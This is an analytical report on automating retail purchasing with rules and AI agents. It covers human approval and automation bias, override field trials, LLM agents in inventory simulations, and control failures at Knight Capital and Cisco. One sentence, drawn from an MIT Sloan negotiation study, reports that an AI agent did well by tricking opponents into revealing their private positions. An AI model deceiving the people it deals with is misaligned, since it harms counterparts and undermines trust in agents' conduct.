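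Bandara and colleagues state that no order goes to a supplier without a manager's approval. But they also say the purchasing agent passes orders to the agent that contacts suppliers and "simultaneously" shows them to the manager, so it is unclear whether the second agent waits for approval. If it doesn't, the manager is approving an order that the supplier already has. Anyone adapting the design would have to settle this in the code.

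Negotiating agents need discretion, since nobody can script the other side's replies. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to negotiate supplier deals with binding terms, at a volume no human team could handle. It doesn't report how far each agent may move on price. The same article covers an MIT Sloan study of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which designers' instructions about manner affected the results. Warm agents did better than ruthless ones, and counterparts routinely walked away from an agent told that only winning mattered. Another agent did well by tricking its opponents into revealing their private positions. A company that writes its highest acceptable price into an agent's instructions may therefore be exposing that price to the supplier. The agent can't reveal the limit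 if it is kept instead in the enterprise system, which rejects any order above it.

### Who sets the limits?

Flowr's purchasing agent runs on a written prompt, published by Bandara and colleagues, that on paper leaves the model very little to choose. The prompt's writer fixed the formula for the order quantity and told the model to rank suppliers by reliability (40%), price (35%) and delivery time (25%). An item goes to human review if confidence in the forecast is below 0.70, no supplier scores above 0.80 for reliability, or demand is more than 40% above its four-week average.

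In practice it leaves more open. The prompt gives weights for reliability and price but no method for converting a score between 0 and 1 and a price in dollars to a common scale. Suppose two suppliers have equal delivery times, and so earn equal points for delivery, but one has a reliability of 0.90 and a price of $10.00 and the other has 0.80 and $8.50. If the better supplier on each measure gets full marks and the worse gets none, the more reliable supplier wins by 40 points to 35, excluding delivery. If each gets marks in proportion to the better one, the cheaper supplier wins by 70.6 to 69.8. Whoever wrote the prompt probably didn't mean to leave that choice open.

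The limits also depend on how accurate the confidence scores are. The author chose the threshold of 0.70, but the scores come from Flowr's forecasting side, which also uses a language model. If they run too high, doubtful forecasts pass unmarked. In the published trial, the model seems to have added a sensible check of its own that was stricter than its instructions. It marked the rice for review because the usual supplier's reliability was 0.71, although the prompt treats a weak supplier as a reason to find an alternative.

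The system marks items based on uncertainty, regardless of how much money is involved. The second marked item was a $399 order of avocados, for which demand was 52% above average because of a promotion. A $5,890 bread order went through unmarked. A manager who reviewed only the marked items would have seen $8,209 of the $30,203 in orders.

Vendors limit what their agents can do alone through default settings. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of thirty prominent agents, covers HubSpot, which sells software for marketing and customer records. It found that HubSpot's agents require approval by default, but that agents which start automatically when data changes can run in the background without it. A customer could therefore keep the default and still have software acting without approval. Across business platforms generally, the survey found that people control each step while they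 build an agent, but that once it is running, it often works at autonomy levels 3 to 5 with nobody involved. The survey relied on public documents up to the end of 2025 and didn't test the agents, so it describes what the products allow more than what customers do with them. It also notes that neither side has full control, because the vendor can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the underlying model.

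Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, let it act without approval more often than new users do. By default, it asks users to approve each action, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's own study. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. The figure is above 40% for people with 750 or more sessions, according to a summary by AgentLab. Experienced users also interrupted the agent somewhat more often, so at least some of them had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That works tolerably well for code, where a programmer can usually undo a mistake, but it would suit payments less.

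Feng and colleagues propose setting an agent's level of autonomy by testing it. Testers first run the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it misses a chosen success rate, they let a user approve or reject its steps, then give advice, and so on, until it passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level. The retailer could do this with last year's stock figures. One weakness is that a success rate doesn't reflect how serious the errors are, so an agent that gets 99% of orders right may pass without help even if the other 1% includes an order for ten times too much.

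The person who writes the rule or prompt and the person who grants the account its permissions together set most of the limits on what the system can do. The approver sees only what those limits allow, usually as one finished proposal, and approves or rejects it.

### Why approval becomes a formality

A manager with 300 requests a day and one hour to answer them has twelve seconds for each. That is enough time to read the item and the quantity, but not to look up the contract price or find out whether the promotion behind a forecast has ended. One open problem that Feng and colleagues list for their level 4 is how to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention.

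Hurrying can even look reasonable to the person doing it. Suppose checking one order properly takes two minutes, which costs $1.50 at $45 an hour, and one order in 25,000 is for 4,000 units of a perishable product instead of 400. The extra 3,600 units cost $90,000 and spoil. That averages $3.60 per order, so checking is worth the money. But a manager who handles 50 orders a night will meet such an order only about once in 500 nights. After well over a year of careful checks that find nothing wrong, a sensible person would conclude that checking is unnecessary.

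Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely on a computer's prompts instead of checking for oneself. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which students performed a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. Students with the aid also often followed its advice when it was wrong, even though they had learned that the instruments contradicting it were always correct.

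Both mistakes can happen in purchasing. A manager may approve a bad order because the software proposed it, or miss an item the software never flagged, such as the one whose order failed on Tuesday night. The students in the simulator differ from experienced buyers, who know their products and have to answer for the result. But the same research group found both kinds of mistake among professional pilots, so expertise doesn't guarantee that people will avoid them.

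The log lists a manager's name beside every order, whether the manager checked it carefully or glanced at it for twelve seconds. The times of the entries are better evidence of how closely orders are reviewed. Three hundred approvals in nine minutes, with no rejections since March, would show that the software is in effect making the decisions, even though each order waits for a person's approval.

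## Do results improve when people can overrule the software?

A manager who accepts 300 orders in nine minutes has almost no effect on the result. Other managers read the software's proposals and change, or override, some they disagree with. A company can test whether overrides help by carrying them out in some shops, ignoring them in others and comparing profits. In trials of this sort at several large retailers, overrides lowered profit in some trials and raised it in others, depending largely on what people knew that was missing from the data and which part of the decision they could change.

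### What people know that the data leave out

In one supermarket chain, store managers could change the orders that an automatic system proposed. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, analysed orders, shipments and till records for 19,417 combinations of item and store in five shops. The managers regularly moved orders from the busiest days to earlier, quieter ones. The system did not account for the extra sales that come from fuller shelves, or for the labour of unpacking and shelving goods, which is harder to spare on busy days because staff are working at the tills.

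Van Donselaar and colleagues then built an ordering method that learned from the managers' changes. It spread the shelving work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same amount of stock. The study used past records and had no control group, so it couldn't measure how much profit the managers' changes brought in. But it shows that a company can learn from an override that managers keep making. Once the formula includes the cost of shelving, managers no longer have to move those orders by hand.

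Overrides can also contain useful knowledge and still lose money overall. An American car parts retailer had software that marked slow-selling products for removal from particular shops. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the software forecast demand from local car registrations, the weather and each product's sales history. The company's buyers rejected more than half of its choices and kept the products. To test these overrides, the retailer ran a twelve-month trial on more than 30,000 products, following the overrides in some shops and ignoring them in a random selection of others. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, report that the overrides cut profitability by 5.77%.

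The buyers' overrides did, however, raise profitability by more than 23% for parts that were new to the market. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets it repaired at a dealer, and the dealer buys parts directly from the manufacturer. The retailer therefore has no sales history for a new part, but a buyer can ask a contact at the manufacturer how many the dealers are ordering. The software had years of sales data for older parts, which made up the vast majority of the range, so the buyers' losses on those parts outweighed their gains on new ones.

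Forecasters in other companies have a similarly mixed record. Goodwin and De Baets pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in *Forecast value added in demand planning* and found that human adjustments typically improved forecasts for only slightly more than half of products. Upward changes were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward changes, especially large ones, usually improved it. The car parts buyers could err in only one direction, because each override kept a product that the software would have removed.

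### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

In a later experiment, also at a chain selling spare parts, merchants could instead change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to decide on stock. For a comparison group of products, the algorithm used its own forecast and nobody intervened. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that the merchants' changes raised profitability by 4.92% on average. The trial involved 17,476 products, 24 merchants and 96 suppliers.

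The researchers also worked out when a change to a forecast improves it. Call the software's error ε, meaning its forecast minus the true demand, and call the merchant's change η. The error after the change is ε + η, and its variance, the usual measure of how widely errors scatter, is:

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

Merchants' changes always add var(η), because people are inconsistent too. The last term, the covariance, is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The total variance falls only if the covariance is below minus half of var(η). In the experiment, var(η) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so the changes reduced the variance by 1,768. With a covariance of −1,000, the merchants would still have had information that the software lacked, but their changes would have increased the variance by 361.

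Kesavan and colleagues sorted the products into ten equal groups by gross margin, meaning unit sales times profit per unit. The top two groups, about 3,500 products, accounted for 97% of the net gain in profit from the merchants' changes. In three of the lower groups, the changes reduced profit slightly. The merchants could have skipped most of their work on established products, where they changed the forecast for roughly 80% of items in both the high-margin and the low-margin half.

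The 5.77% loss and the 4.92% gain need not conflict. Suppose a shop sells two of a certain part a year, and a buyer hears from the manufacturer that demand is rising to three. In the 2020 experiment, the buyer could only keep the part or let it go, so keeping it would replace the software's whole calculation with one opinion. In the 2025 experiment, the buyer would raise the forecast from two to three, and the algorithm would still work out whether three sales a year justify the stock. An error in the forecast may change the decision only slightly or not at all, whereas a mistaken veto reverses it. The merchants in the 2025 experiment could also adjust the forecast up or down, and their changes nearly cancelled out on average.

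In both experiments, people's changes improved results for new products. In the 2025 experiment, merchants' changes cut the mean squared error of forecasts for new products by more than half and left it almost the same for established ones. People also raised profit on established products with high margins in 2025, but the 2020 experiment found losses for mature products as a group. A plausible explanation is that people changed an input in one experiment and a decision in the other, but nobody has tried both designs on the same products at the same time.

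### Which overrides to block

The fashion retailer Zalando tested whether it could tell good overrides from bad ones in advance. An algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, usually once a week. Category managers, who each follow one part of the fashion market, can then choose a deeper discount. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that these overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and brought in 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

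Zalando's managers can spot a new trend before it appears in the sales data. But they set the same discount in every country, and an average category contains about 39,000 products. A separate group of pricing managers has to approve the changes, sometimes thousands at a time, and checks only whether the overall level of discount suits the country, not whether each price is right.

For the first trial, the researchers used Zalando's own forecast to predict the profit margin at the algorithm's price and at the manager's price. They took the half of the overrides that looked worst by this comparison, covering 32,897 products in twelve countries. For fifteen days they blocked these overrides for a randomly chosen group, without telling the category managers. As a result, prices in that group were 30% higher, sales were 65% lower and revenue was 60% lower, but profit was 237% higher.

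That trial included only overrides that the company already expected to do badly. The second trial covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for thirteen days and blocked every override in the treatment group. Among products where managers had overridden the software, prices rose 14% and revenue fell 38%, with no clear change in profit. When the researchers split the overrides at the median of the same prediction, blocking the half predicted to do better reduced profit. Blocking the other half seemed to raise profit, but the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

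Zalando could therefore do better by blocking the overrides with the worst predicted results and allowing the rest, and it already had the forecast needed to do this. However, two weeks is a short time to judge a discount. Managers often cut prices to clear goods that aren't selling, and a company that blocks the cut may make more per coat in October but be left with unsold coats in March.

Overrides also affect the algorithm's later decisions. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), the consultancy's summary of a paper co-written by its own Maxime Cohen, notes that prices set by managers affect the sales data the algorithm learns from. If the company doesn't record which prices people set, nobody can later tell a rise in demand from the effect of a manager's discount.

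### When nobody can overrule the software

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, went further and let algorithms place orders that human buyers couldn't change. Its Tmall Mart business compared the algorithms with the buyers from August 2020 to November 2021. Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* reports that the algorithms did best with slow-moving goods, such as toilet brushes. Buyers kept ordering the fast-moving ones, such as toilet paper, and goods with frequent promotions, which need coordination with marketing.

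During the pandemic, the products people managed had larger orders but sold out more often. When every retailer wants more stock, a large order takes longer to arrive, so a worried buyer who doubles an order may have an empty shelf for longer. One of Alibaba's algorithms estimated this effect of order size. Linwei Xin, one of the researchers, gives the example of an order twice the normal size that takes 30% longer to arrive, with the share delivered falling by 20%.

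The researchers projected that a simpler algorithm would improve Alibaba's result by $19 million a year on goods with daily sales of $10 million, and that the one allowing for suppliers' reactions would improve it by $31 million. Those gains equal about 0.5% and 0.8% of the goods' annual sales. Three of the four researchers worked for Alibaba. By the end, algorithms were ordering more than half of Tmall Mart's products, and the number of products each buyer managed had dropped by 70%.

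Alibaba later studied how much freedom to give such an algorithm. According to Columbia Business School, whose professor Will Ma took part, systems that could choose any order quantity often made odd decisions and needed constant tuning. Their replacement, DeepStock, chooses a target stock level and then orders only the shortfall, much as a reorder-point rule does. This stops it from placing a large order when the warehouse is already full. DeepStock was more stable and easier to train, and goods spent less time in warehouses without running out more often. By late 2025 it was ordering for more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. The researchers estimate that it reduced stock by $50 million, saving more than $1.8 million a year in capital costs.

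Other companies have also started with products that need little human attention. JD.com, another Chinese retailer, ran a 30-day test of a new ordering model in September 2025. *ORPR* (2025) reports that managers favoured products with a high "automation rate", meaning that staff were already carrying out most of the software's orders unchanged. This made the comparison cleaner but left out many of the products where people most often see a reason to intervene. Tests like these show that software can run unattended on slow sellers and steady products, but they provide much less evidence about new products, promotions and goods in short supply.

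### Language models that place orders

Alibaba's algorithms learned from large amounts of the company's ordering data. A general-purpose language model can start with a product description and a few weeks of sales data, and has far more discretion. Researchers tested many such models as buyers in 2026, almost entirely in simulations.

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini on 1,320 cases, 600 of them built from real sales at the fashion chain H&M. The score is profit as a share of the most a seller could make by serving every customer and never holding leftover stock. A standard ordering formula alone scored 0.445, and Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 0.494. When Gemini 3 Flash saw the formula's suggestion and could change it, the score rose to 0.538.

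The formula and the model failed in different situations. In one set of cases, a quarter of all orders never arrived. The formula kept counting the lost goods as on their way and scored 0.154. The model could detect that a delivery was overdue and order again, and with the formula's help it scored 0.385. But when demand varied randomly around a steady average, the formula alone scored 0.802 and the model alone scored 0.653, because the model sometimes treated random variation as a trend. The model also took too little account of costs. When the researchers made running out much more expensive than overstocking, it had stock left over about as often as before.

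The benefit of combining a language model with an ordering formula depends on the model. In *SabreAgent* (2026), Grok 4.1 Fast's score rose from 0.459 alone to 0.514 when it could revise the formula's order, while GPT-5 Mini's rose only from 0.460 to 0.461. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026), which tested the much older GPT-4o, also found a formal solver hard to replace, and traced the model's worse performance to goods it had ordered but not yet received.

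Baek and colleagues then added people. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants played an ordering game on up to three products each, under different arrangements:

| Who chose the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| The formula | 0.376 |
| A person who saw the formula's suggestion | 0.466 |
| The model, which saw the formula's suggestion | 0.482 |
| The model, with optional advice from a person every four rounds | 0.464 |
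| A person who saw both suggestions and the model's reasons | 0.534 |

In these ordering games, people helped most when they saw the model's reasoning and made the final decision themselves. They noticed lost orders that the model had missed, and in a game about blazers they ordered less in summer and more towards autumn. When people only gave the model occasional advice, the results were no better than the model's alone. But the players managed one product at a time and could read the model's reasoning, so the benefit of human decisions probably wouldn't carry over to a manager with twelve seconds per order.

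An average can also hide very bad runs. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, used the Beer Game, a classroom exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next one up the chain. Each pays for stock it holds and for orders it can't fill, and deliveries take about two weeks. Players who forget the goods already on their way order too much, and the error grows as it passes up the chain. Long and colleagues gave all four roles to AI agents and compared them with more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 33% below the students', and that of Qwen-3 4B, a much smaller model, was 77% below. Then they looked at how much the cost varied over 30 identical games:

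| Agents | Average cost | Worst of 30 games | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Customer demand was the same in every game, so the differences came from the agents. Asking the model 10 or even 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help, because the model repeated the same faulty reasoning, such as overreacting to unfilled orders. The cap limited each agent's total spending to twice total customer demand. It needed no training and cut the cost of the worst game by 45%. A company would find such a cap harder to set because it doesn't know next year's demand, and a cap that is too tight would block a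 sensible order during a real surge.

A model can also understand the problem and still order badly. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), agents ran an electronics importer for 26 weeks and could detect hidden problems, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, only through noisy warning signs. Each week the agent had to write down what it thought was happening. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 correctly identified 84% to 88% of the problems, usually within a week. Two of the four still had higher costs than a simple rule that ordered up to a fixed target and ignored every warning sign. Those two ran out of stock least often in the weeks when they had identified a problem, and they appear from the records to have overspent on protection. Air freight cost $15 a unit and sea freight $4, so an agent that flies goods in at every sign of trouble can lose more than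 the shortages would have cost. Approvers who find an agent's explanation convincing still need to check what the order costs.

The best result so far comes from a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) had agents run 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, with demand modelled on a real operator's sales. Each agent started with 40,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with an average of 309,350 yuan, compared with 210,970 for a conventional rule-based program, and beat the program in all three of its runs. The other four models, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3, averaged between 91,520 and 148,430 yuan and lost to the program every time.

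Some of the failures were common stock-control mistakes. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times in about a month, although some of the products weren't selling. It already had 2,158 units of one such product in the warehouse when it ordered another 80. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted very little stock, but its machines were completely empty on a quarter of all days.

GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, too late for any of these tests. The poor scores of GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4o therefore show little about what a current agent can do on average. Three runs per model are also too few to measure how often a current agent goes badly wrong.

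A company can also have a language model write the ordering formula and then let ordinary software apply it. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol produced a formula that starts with a target stock level, subtracts the stock expected when the new order arrives, adjusts for uncertainty, and limits the order to a fixed cap. As with any fixed rule, an analyst can test the formula on last year's sales and change the cap before the software places any orders.

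### Where people should be able to step in

For the retailer with 500 items, these results favour letting buyers correct the forecast and settings rather than approve 50 orders a night. Correcting the forecast for item 317 would have ended its cycle of orders and discounts, but rejecting one order would not have.

People should spend their time first on new products and those with the highest margins, where overrides earned the most. The retailer should still be able to stop an order, because a buyer may hear that a supplier is about to close or that a product is unsafe. The enterprise system should enforce a fixed spending limit on an AI agent, so that the limit holds even when the agent's reasoning is wrong.

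The retailer also needs to find out whether its own buyers' overrides help. It could copy Zalando on a small scale by recording the software's figure beside each buyer's figure and ignoring a random tenth of the overrides for low-value items. After some months it would know which kinds of override to encourage. Without such a test, buyers remember an override that saved a sale but may never learn how their other overrides turned out.

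These trials can't show how much protection a company needs against rare, very large losses. If one order in 25,000 is disastrously large, as in the earlier example, a retailer that places 50 orders a night has about a 48% chance of getting through a year-long trial without one. In a fifteen-day trial like Zalando's first, the chance is 97%. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* mentions a real case in which pricing software offered thousands of products for a penny.

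Some scoring methods hide such losses. Baek and colleagues counted every loss as zero so that a few disasters wouldn't dominate the average. A run that lost ten times the possible profit got the same score as one that broke even. This is reasonable for comparing ordering methods, but a company deciding whether to let an agent order unattended also needs to see the worst results.

Profit figures also leave out the effects on customers and suppliers. Zalando's 237% gain came from products whose prices had gone up 30%, and the researchers didn't measure the effect on customers. If a retailer orders 4,000 units of fresh food by mistake and cancels the next day, the supplier may be left with the food, but the retailer's trial would show no loss. The Beer Game is unusual in adding up the costs of all four companies in the supply chain. When Long and colleagues trained each agent only to reduce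 its own company's costs, the whole chain did worse than with untrained agents.

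## How do automatic actions go wrong, and which controls stop them?

One night the retailer's software reloads the sales history in its data warehouse, and a fault in the reload counts every sale ten times. The stock figures come from the enterprise system and are still right. But the software now calculates that each item sells 400 units a day instead of 40, with a standard deviation of 120 instead of 12, so the reorder point becomes:

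400 × 5 + 1.645 × 120 × √5 ≈ 2,441 units

The retailer seldom has more than about 650 units of an item in stock and on order combined, so all 500 items are now below their reorder points. For each item, the software orders ten days of forecast demand, which has risen to 4,000 units, or $100,000. The night's orders total $50 million instead of the usual $500,000. The tenfold error in the data has raised spending a hundredfold because the software places ten times as many orders, each ten times as large.

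The retailer normally holds about $3 million of stock, and it has just bought 100 days' supply of everything. If every item sells for $40, as item 317 does, it takes in about $800,000 a day. When the suppliers' invoices fall due in 30 days, it will have taken in $24 million, less than half of what it owes.

### Checking the data before the rule runs

The retailer could catch this fault early by checking the data warehouse against figures from other sources. The reloaded data show $8 million of sales for yesterday, but the bank received $800,000. The data also show 400 sales of an item that had 262 units on the shelf and no delivery.

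Even without a second source, the retailer has a good check in its daily total, which is about 20,000 units across all items. If items varied independently, that total would typically differ from its average by only about 270 units. A holiday or a storm affects many items at once, so the retailer should allow a wider band, perhaps 30% either way. An error that doubles recorded sales would still fall far outside that band.

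When the check fails, the software should keep yesterday's settings and alert someone. That night's run then uses the old reorder point of 244 and spends the usual $500,000. If a single item's forecast changes by more than 25% overnight, the software can also keep the old forecast until a buyer confirms the change.

Old or fictitious data can do similar damage. In October 2011 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, used test data for a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. On Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using the test data to quote prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight could not test whether its systems were relying on stale data. It fixed the system that had failed but did not consider whether others could send erroneous orders.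 Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

### What a spending limit would have stopped

Suppose the retailer has no data check, but its enterprise system rejects any automatic order above $20,000, twice the normal size. The system rejects all 500 orders, so the retailer spends nothing. It also blocks the orders for the 50 or so items that really needed stock, so a buyer has to order those the next morning.

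A limit of $1 million a night instead lets through the first ten orders the software sends, and the enterprise system blocks the other 490, worth $49 million. On average, only one of the ten that get through is for an item that was running low.

The limit per order works better against the tenfold error and worse against smaller ones. If the reload counts every sale twice, the reorder point rises to 488 and each order rises to 800 units, which cost exactly $20,000. About 350 items fall below the new reorder point, and all of their orders pass the limit.

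| Fault | What the software tries to order in a night | Spending with a $20,000 limit per order | Spending with a $1 million nightly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sale counted ten times | 500 orders, $50 million | Nothing | $1 million |
| Every sale counted twice | About 350 orders, $7 million | $7 million | $1 million |
| A rule that reorders every night while stock is below 244 | About 250 orders, $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $1 million |
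| Demand for one item falls and nobody updates its setting | About 50 orders, $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

The nightly limit would work better still if the enterprise system totaled the whole batch before sending any orders. It could then hold all 500 for a person to review, and the tenfold error would cost nothing.

Neither limit would do much to prevent the surplus in the earlier example, in which someone raises a setting from ten days' demand to twenty. Each order costs $20,000, the nightly total averages $1 million, and the surplus builds up over ten nights. To catch this, the retailer needs a limit on the total value of stock and open orders, which is normally a little over $5 million. A $7 million limit would stop the buying after three or four nights.

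A company could have the software reduce an excessive order to the limit instead of rejecting it. Chen, Hu and Li (2022) analysed limits of this kind in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*. In their example, a petrol station's software recommends $5.10 a gallon. The manager won't go above $5.00 because the station round the corner charges $4.80, so the price becomes $5.00. In general, if the software chooses X and the person's upper limit is H, the company uses the smaller of X and H.

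That makes sense for prices, since the station has to charge something, but it is risky for orders. If the enterprise system reduced each of the 500 orders to $20,000, the retailer would still spend $10 million, mostly on items it didn't need. The orders would also look fairly ordinary, so a buyer would have less reason to investigate.

Chen and colleagues also worked out when a fixed limit is worth having. The limit usually adds nothing if the software's decisions keep getting closer to the best ones as data accumulate. It can help when the software lacks information about competitors, when its model has the wrong form, or when errors have contaminated the data. Their detailed results are for linear regression, a simple prediction method, but the conclusion about contaminated data fits the retailer well, since its limits would seem useless after a year of clean data.

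A false alarm costs this retailer little. If a limit wrongly holds up a normal night's orders and a buyer releases them a day late, stock meant to last five days has to last six. The retailer then loses about nine more sales of each of the 50 items. At $15 profit a unit, the delay costs about $7,000, which the retailer could afford every month.

### Settings that go out of date

The faulty reload would not have changed a reorder point that someone typed in by hand, but that number would also stay at 244 if demand fell to ten units a day. A reorder point that the software recalculates every night adjusts to changes in demand, but also to errors in the data.

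Cisco, the largest maker of the equipment that directs internet traffic, had a famous case of outdated expectations. In April 2001, it announced that quarterly revenue would fall about 30% from $6.7 billion and that it expected to write off about $2.5 billion of excess stock (Cisco, 2001). Its annual report gives the actual charge as $2.25 billion. Cisco reduced that by $187 million the next quarter, mainly because suppliers settled for less than it had expected.

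Some later accounts blame Cisco's automated inventory system. John Chambers, the chief executive, had invited that explanation. He had assured investors that the company's systems could forecast demand with near-scientific precision, according to Dataquest's *Cisco’s Comeback*. After the slump, he told analysts that "we never built models to anticipate something of this magnitude", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cisco’s Slump Kills Off Some High-Tech Myths* (2001).

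The forecasts do seem to have been badly wrong, partly because they relied on inflated orders. Ian Bell, a former manager, told the newspaper that some customers ordered two or three times what they needed to make sure they got it on time. If a customer orders 300 routers in the hope of receiving 100, a forecast based on orders is three times too high. The bank comparison that catches the faulty reload wouldn't catch this, since customers had actually placed every order.

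But people decided to stockpile. According to its annual report, Cisco had deliberately built up components with long delivery times, and committed to buying more, because of earlier shortages. The finance chief, Larry Carter, said Cisco kept increasing its stock to meet rising demand. Techdirt's *What Went Wrong At Cisco* (2001), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says executives misread the backlog of orders and pressed on despite warnings from rivals. Neither the announcement nor the annual report mentions software that bought anything by itself.

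Cisco had an interest in presenting the fall as unforeseeable, and the former employees were speaking after the event. Still, the two accounts are reasonably consistent. The software supplied a forecast that assumed growth would continue, and executives trusted it and bought more than it called for. If the same forecast had fed an ordering rule, the result might have been similar, but there would have been nobody to ask about it.

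A company can reduce this risk by regularly calculating what it would owe, including for undelivered orders, if sales fell by 30% next quarter. By July 2001, Cisco had used $572 million of the money it had set aside, spending $329 million of it on settling purchase commitments and only $105 million on stock it scrapped.

Individual settings need a check too. If item 317 sells 70 units in a week when its setting implies 280, the difference is more than six standard deviations, so even a crude test would flag it. The retailer could also make every setting expire after, say, 90 days. The software would then only draft orders until a buyer renewed the setting.

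### Orders that repeat

Knight's much larger loss came on August 1, 2012. One of its automatic routers received "parent" orders for shares and, for each one, sent one or more "child" orders to stock exchanges and other trading venues. Knight was installing new code in the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened that day.

The new code replaced an old function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to stop once a parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it. The new code also reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on. These changes would have been harmless if the old function had been removed from all eight of the router's servers, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked.

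When the market opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the marker switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders without checking how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of the order system recorded that the parent orders were full, but the router never received that information. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

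The retailer's rule that places an order every night while stock is low has the same basic fault, because it doesn't account for orders it has already placed. Trading software can repeat the mistake thousands of times a second, whereas a retailer's suppliers might phone to question the repeated orders.

One defence is to compare what goes into a system with what comes out. The SEC faulted Knight for having no such control in its router, where the gap between 212 incoming orders and millions of outgoing ones would have been hard to miss. A purchasing system can make this comparison by giving each order request a unique number, such as the item number followed by the date. If the connection fails after the enterprise system has created the order but before it replies, the flow may send the request again. The enterprise system then finds that the number has already been used and does not create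 a second order.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but it hadn't connected the limit to the router, so orders kept going out. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Senior staff watched them grow on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

### Warnings that nobody acts on

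From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent 97 e-mails to a group of staff before trading began at 9:30. The e-mails named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards.

Knight hadn't designed these e-mails as alerts, and the people who received them generally didn't read them. For a warning to work, a company has to assign one person to answer it within a set time and decide what happens if the time runs out. For an ordering system, the safest default is to hold the orders. If Knight's router had stayed disconnected until someone explained the error in the 97 e-mails, the error would have done little more than delay the start of trading.

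The opposite fault, in which no action happens, produces no warning. This makes the earlier case of the expired password, where the rule fired once for each item and the flow failed, hard to notice. The retailer can look for it by counting orders. It averages about 50 a night, and if items run low independently, the number should nearly always be between 30 and 70. With an alert set for counts outside that range, a night with 250 orders would trigger it, and so would a night with none, which the retailer would learn about the next morning, days before the first shelf is empty.

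The enterprise system needs to count the orders, because the program that sends them may count some that never arrived.

### Rules that react to one another

Counting how often each rule runs wouldn't reveal the retailer's cycle of orders and discounts, because both run at a normal rate. Each reacts to a stock figure that the other has changed. Cisco and its customers seem to have been in a similar loop. Shortages led customers to order more than they needed, and Cisco responded to the larger orders by buying more parts.

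A retailer with a hundred rules can look for such loops by listing what each rule reads and what it changes. If one rule reads stock and changes the price, and another reads stock and places orders, they can affect each other through sales. The retailer could then have the software alert a buyer whenever both rules act on the same item within 60 days. Blocking the second rule would only delay the next order, because the wrong demand figure of 40 a day would remain.

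Automatic rules can also affect people outside the company. In 37 of the stocks that Knight traded by mistake, its trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. Other traders bought and sold at those prices. A large retailer whose software suddenly orders 100 days' supply could push up a supplier's prices, and other buyers' software would treat the increase as a real change in the market.

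### Accounts that can do too much

The usual way to stop one person from stealing is segregation of duties, the rule that no one person or account may request, approve and pay for the same purchase. A buyer who could do all three could invent a supplier, order goods that don't exist, approve the invoice and send the money to a private bank account. If three people share the steps, all three would have to conspire to do this.

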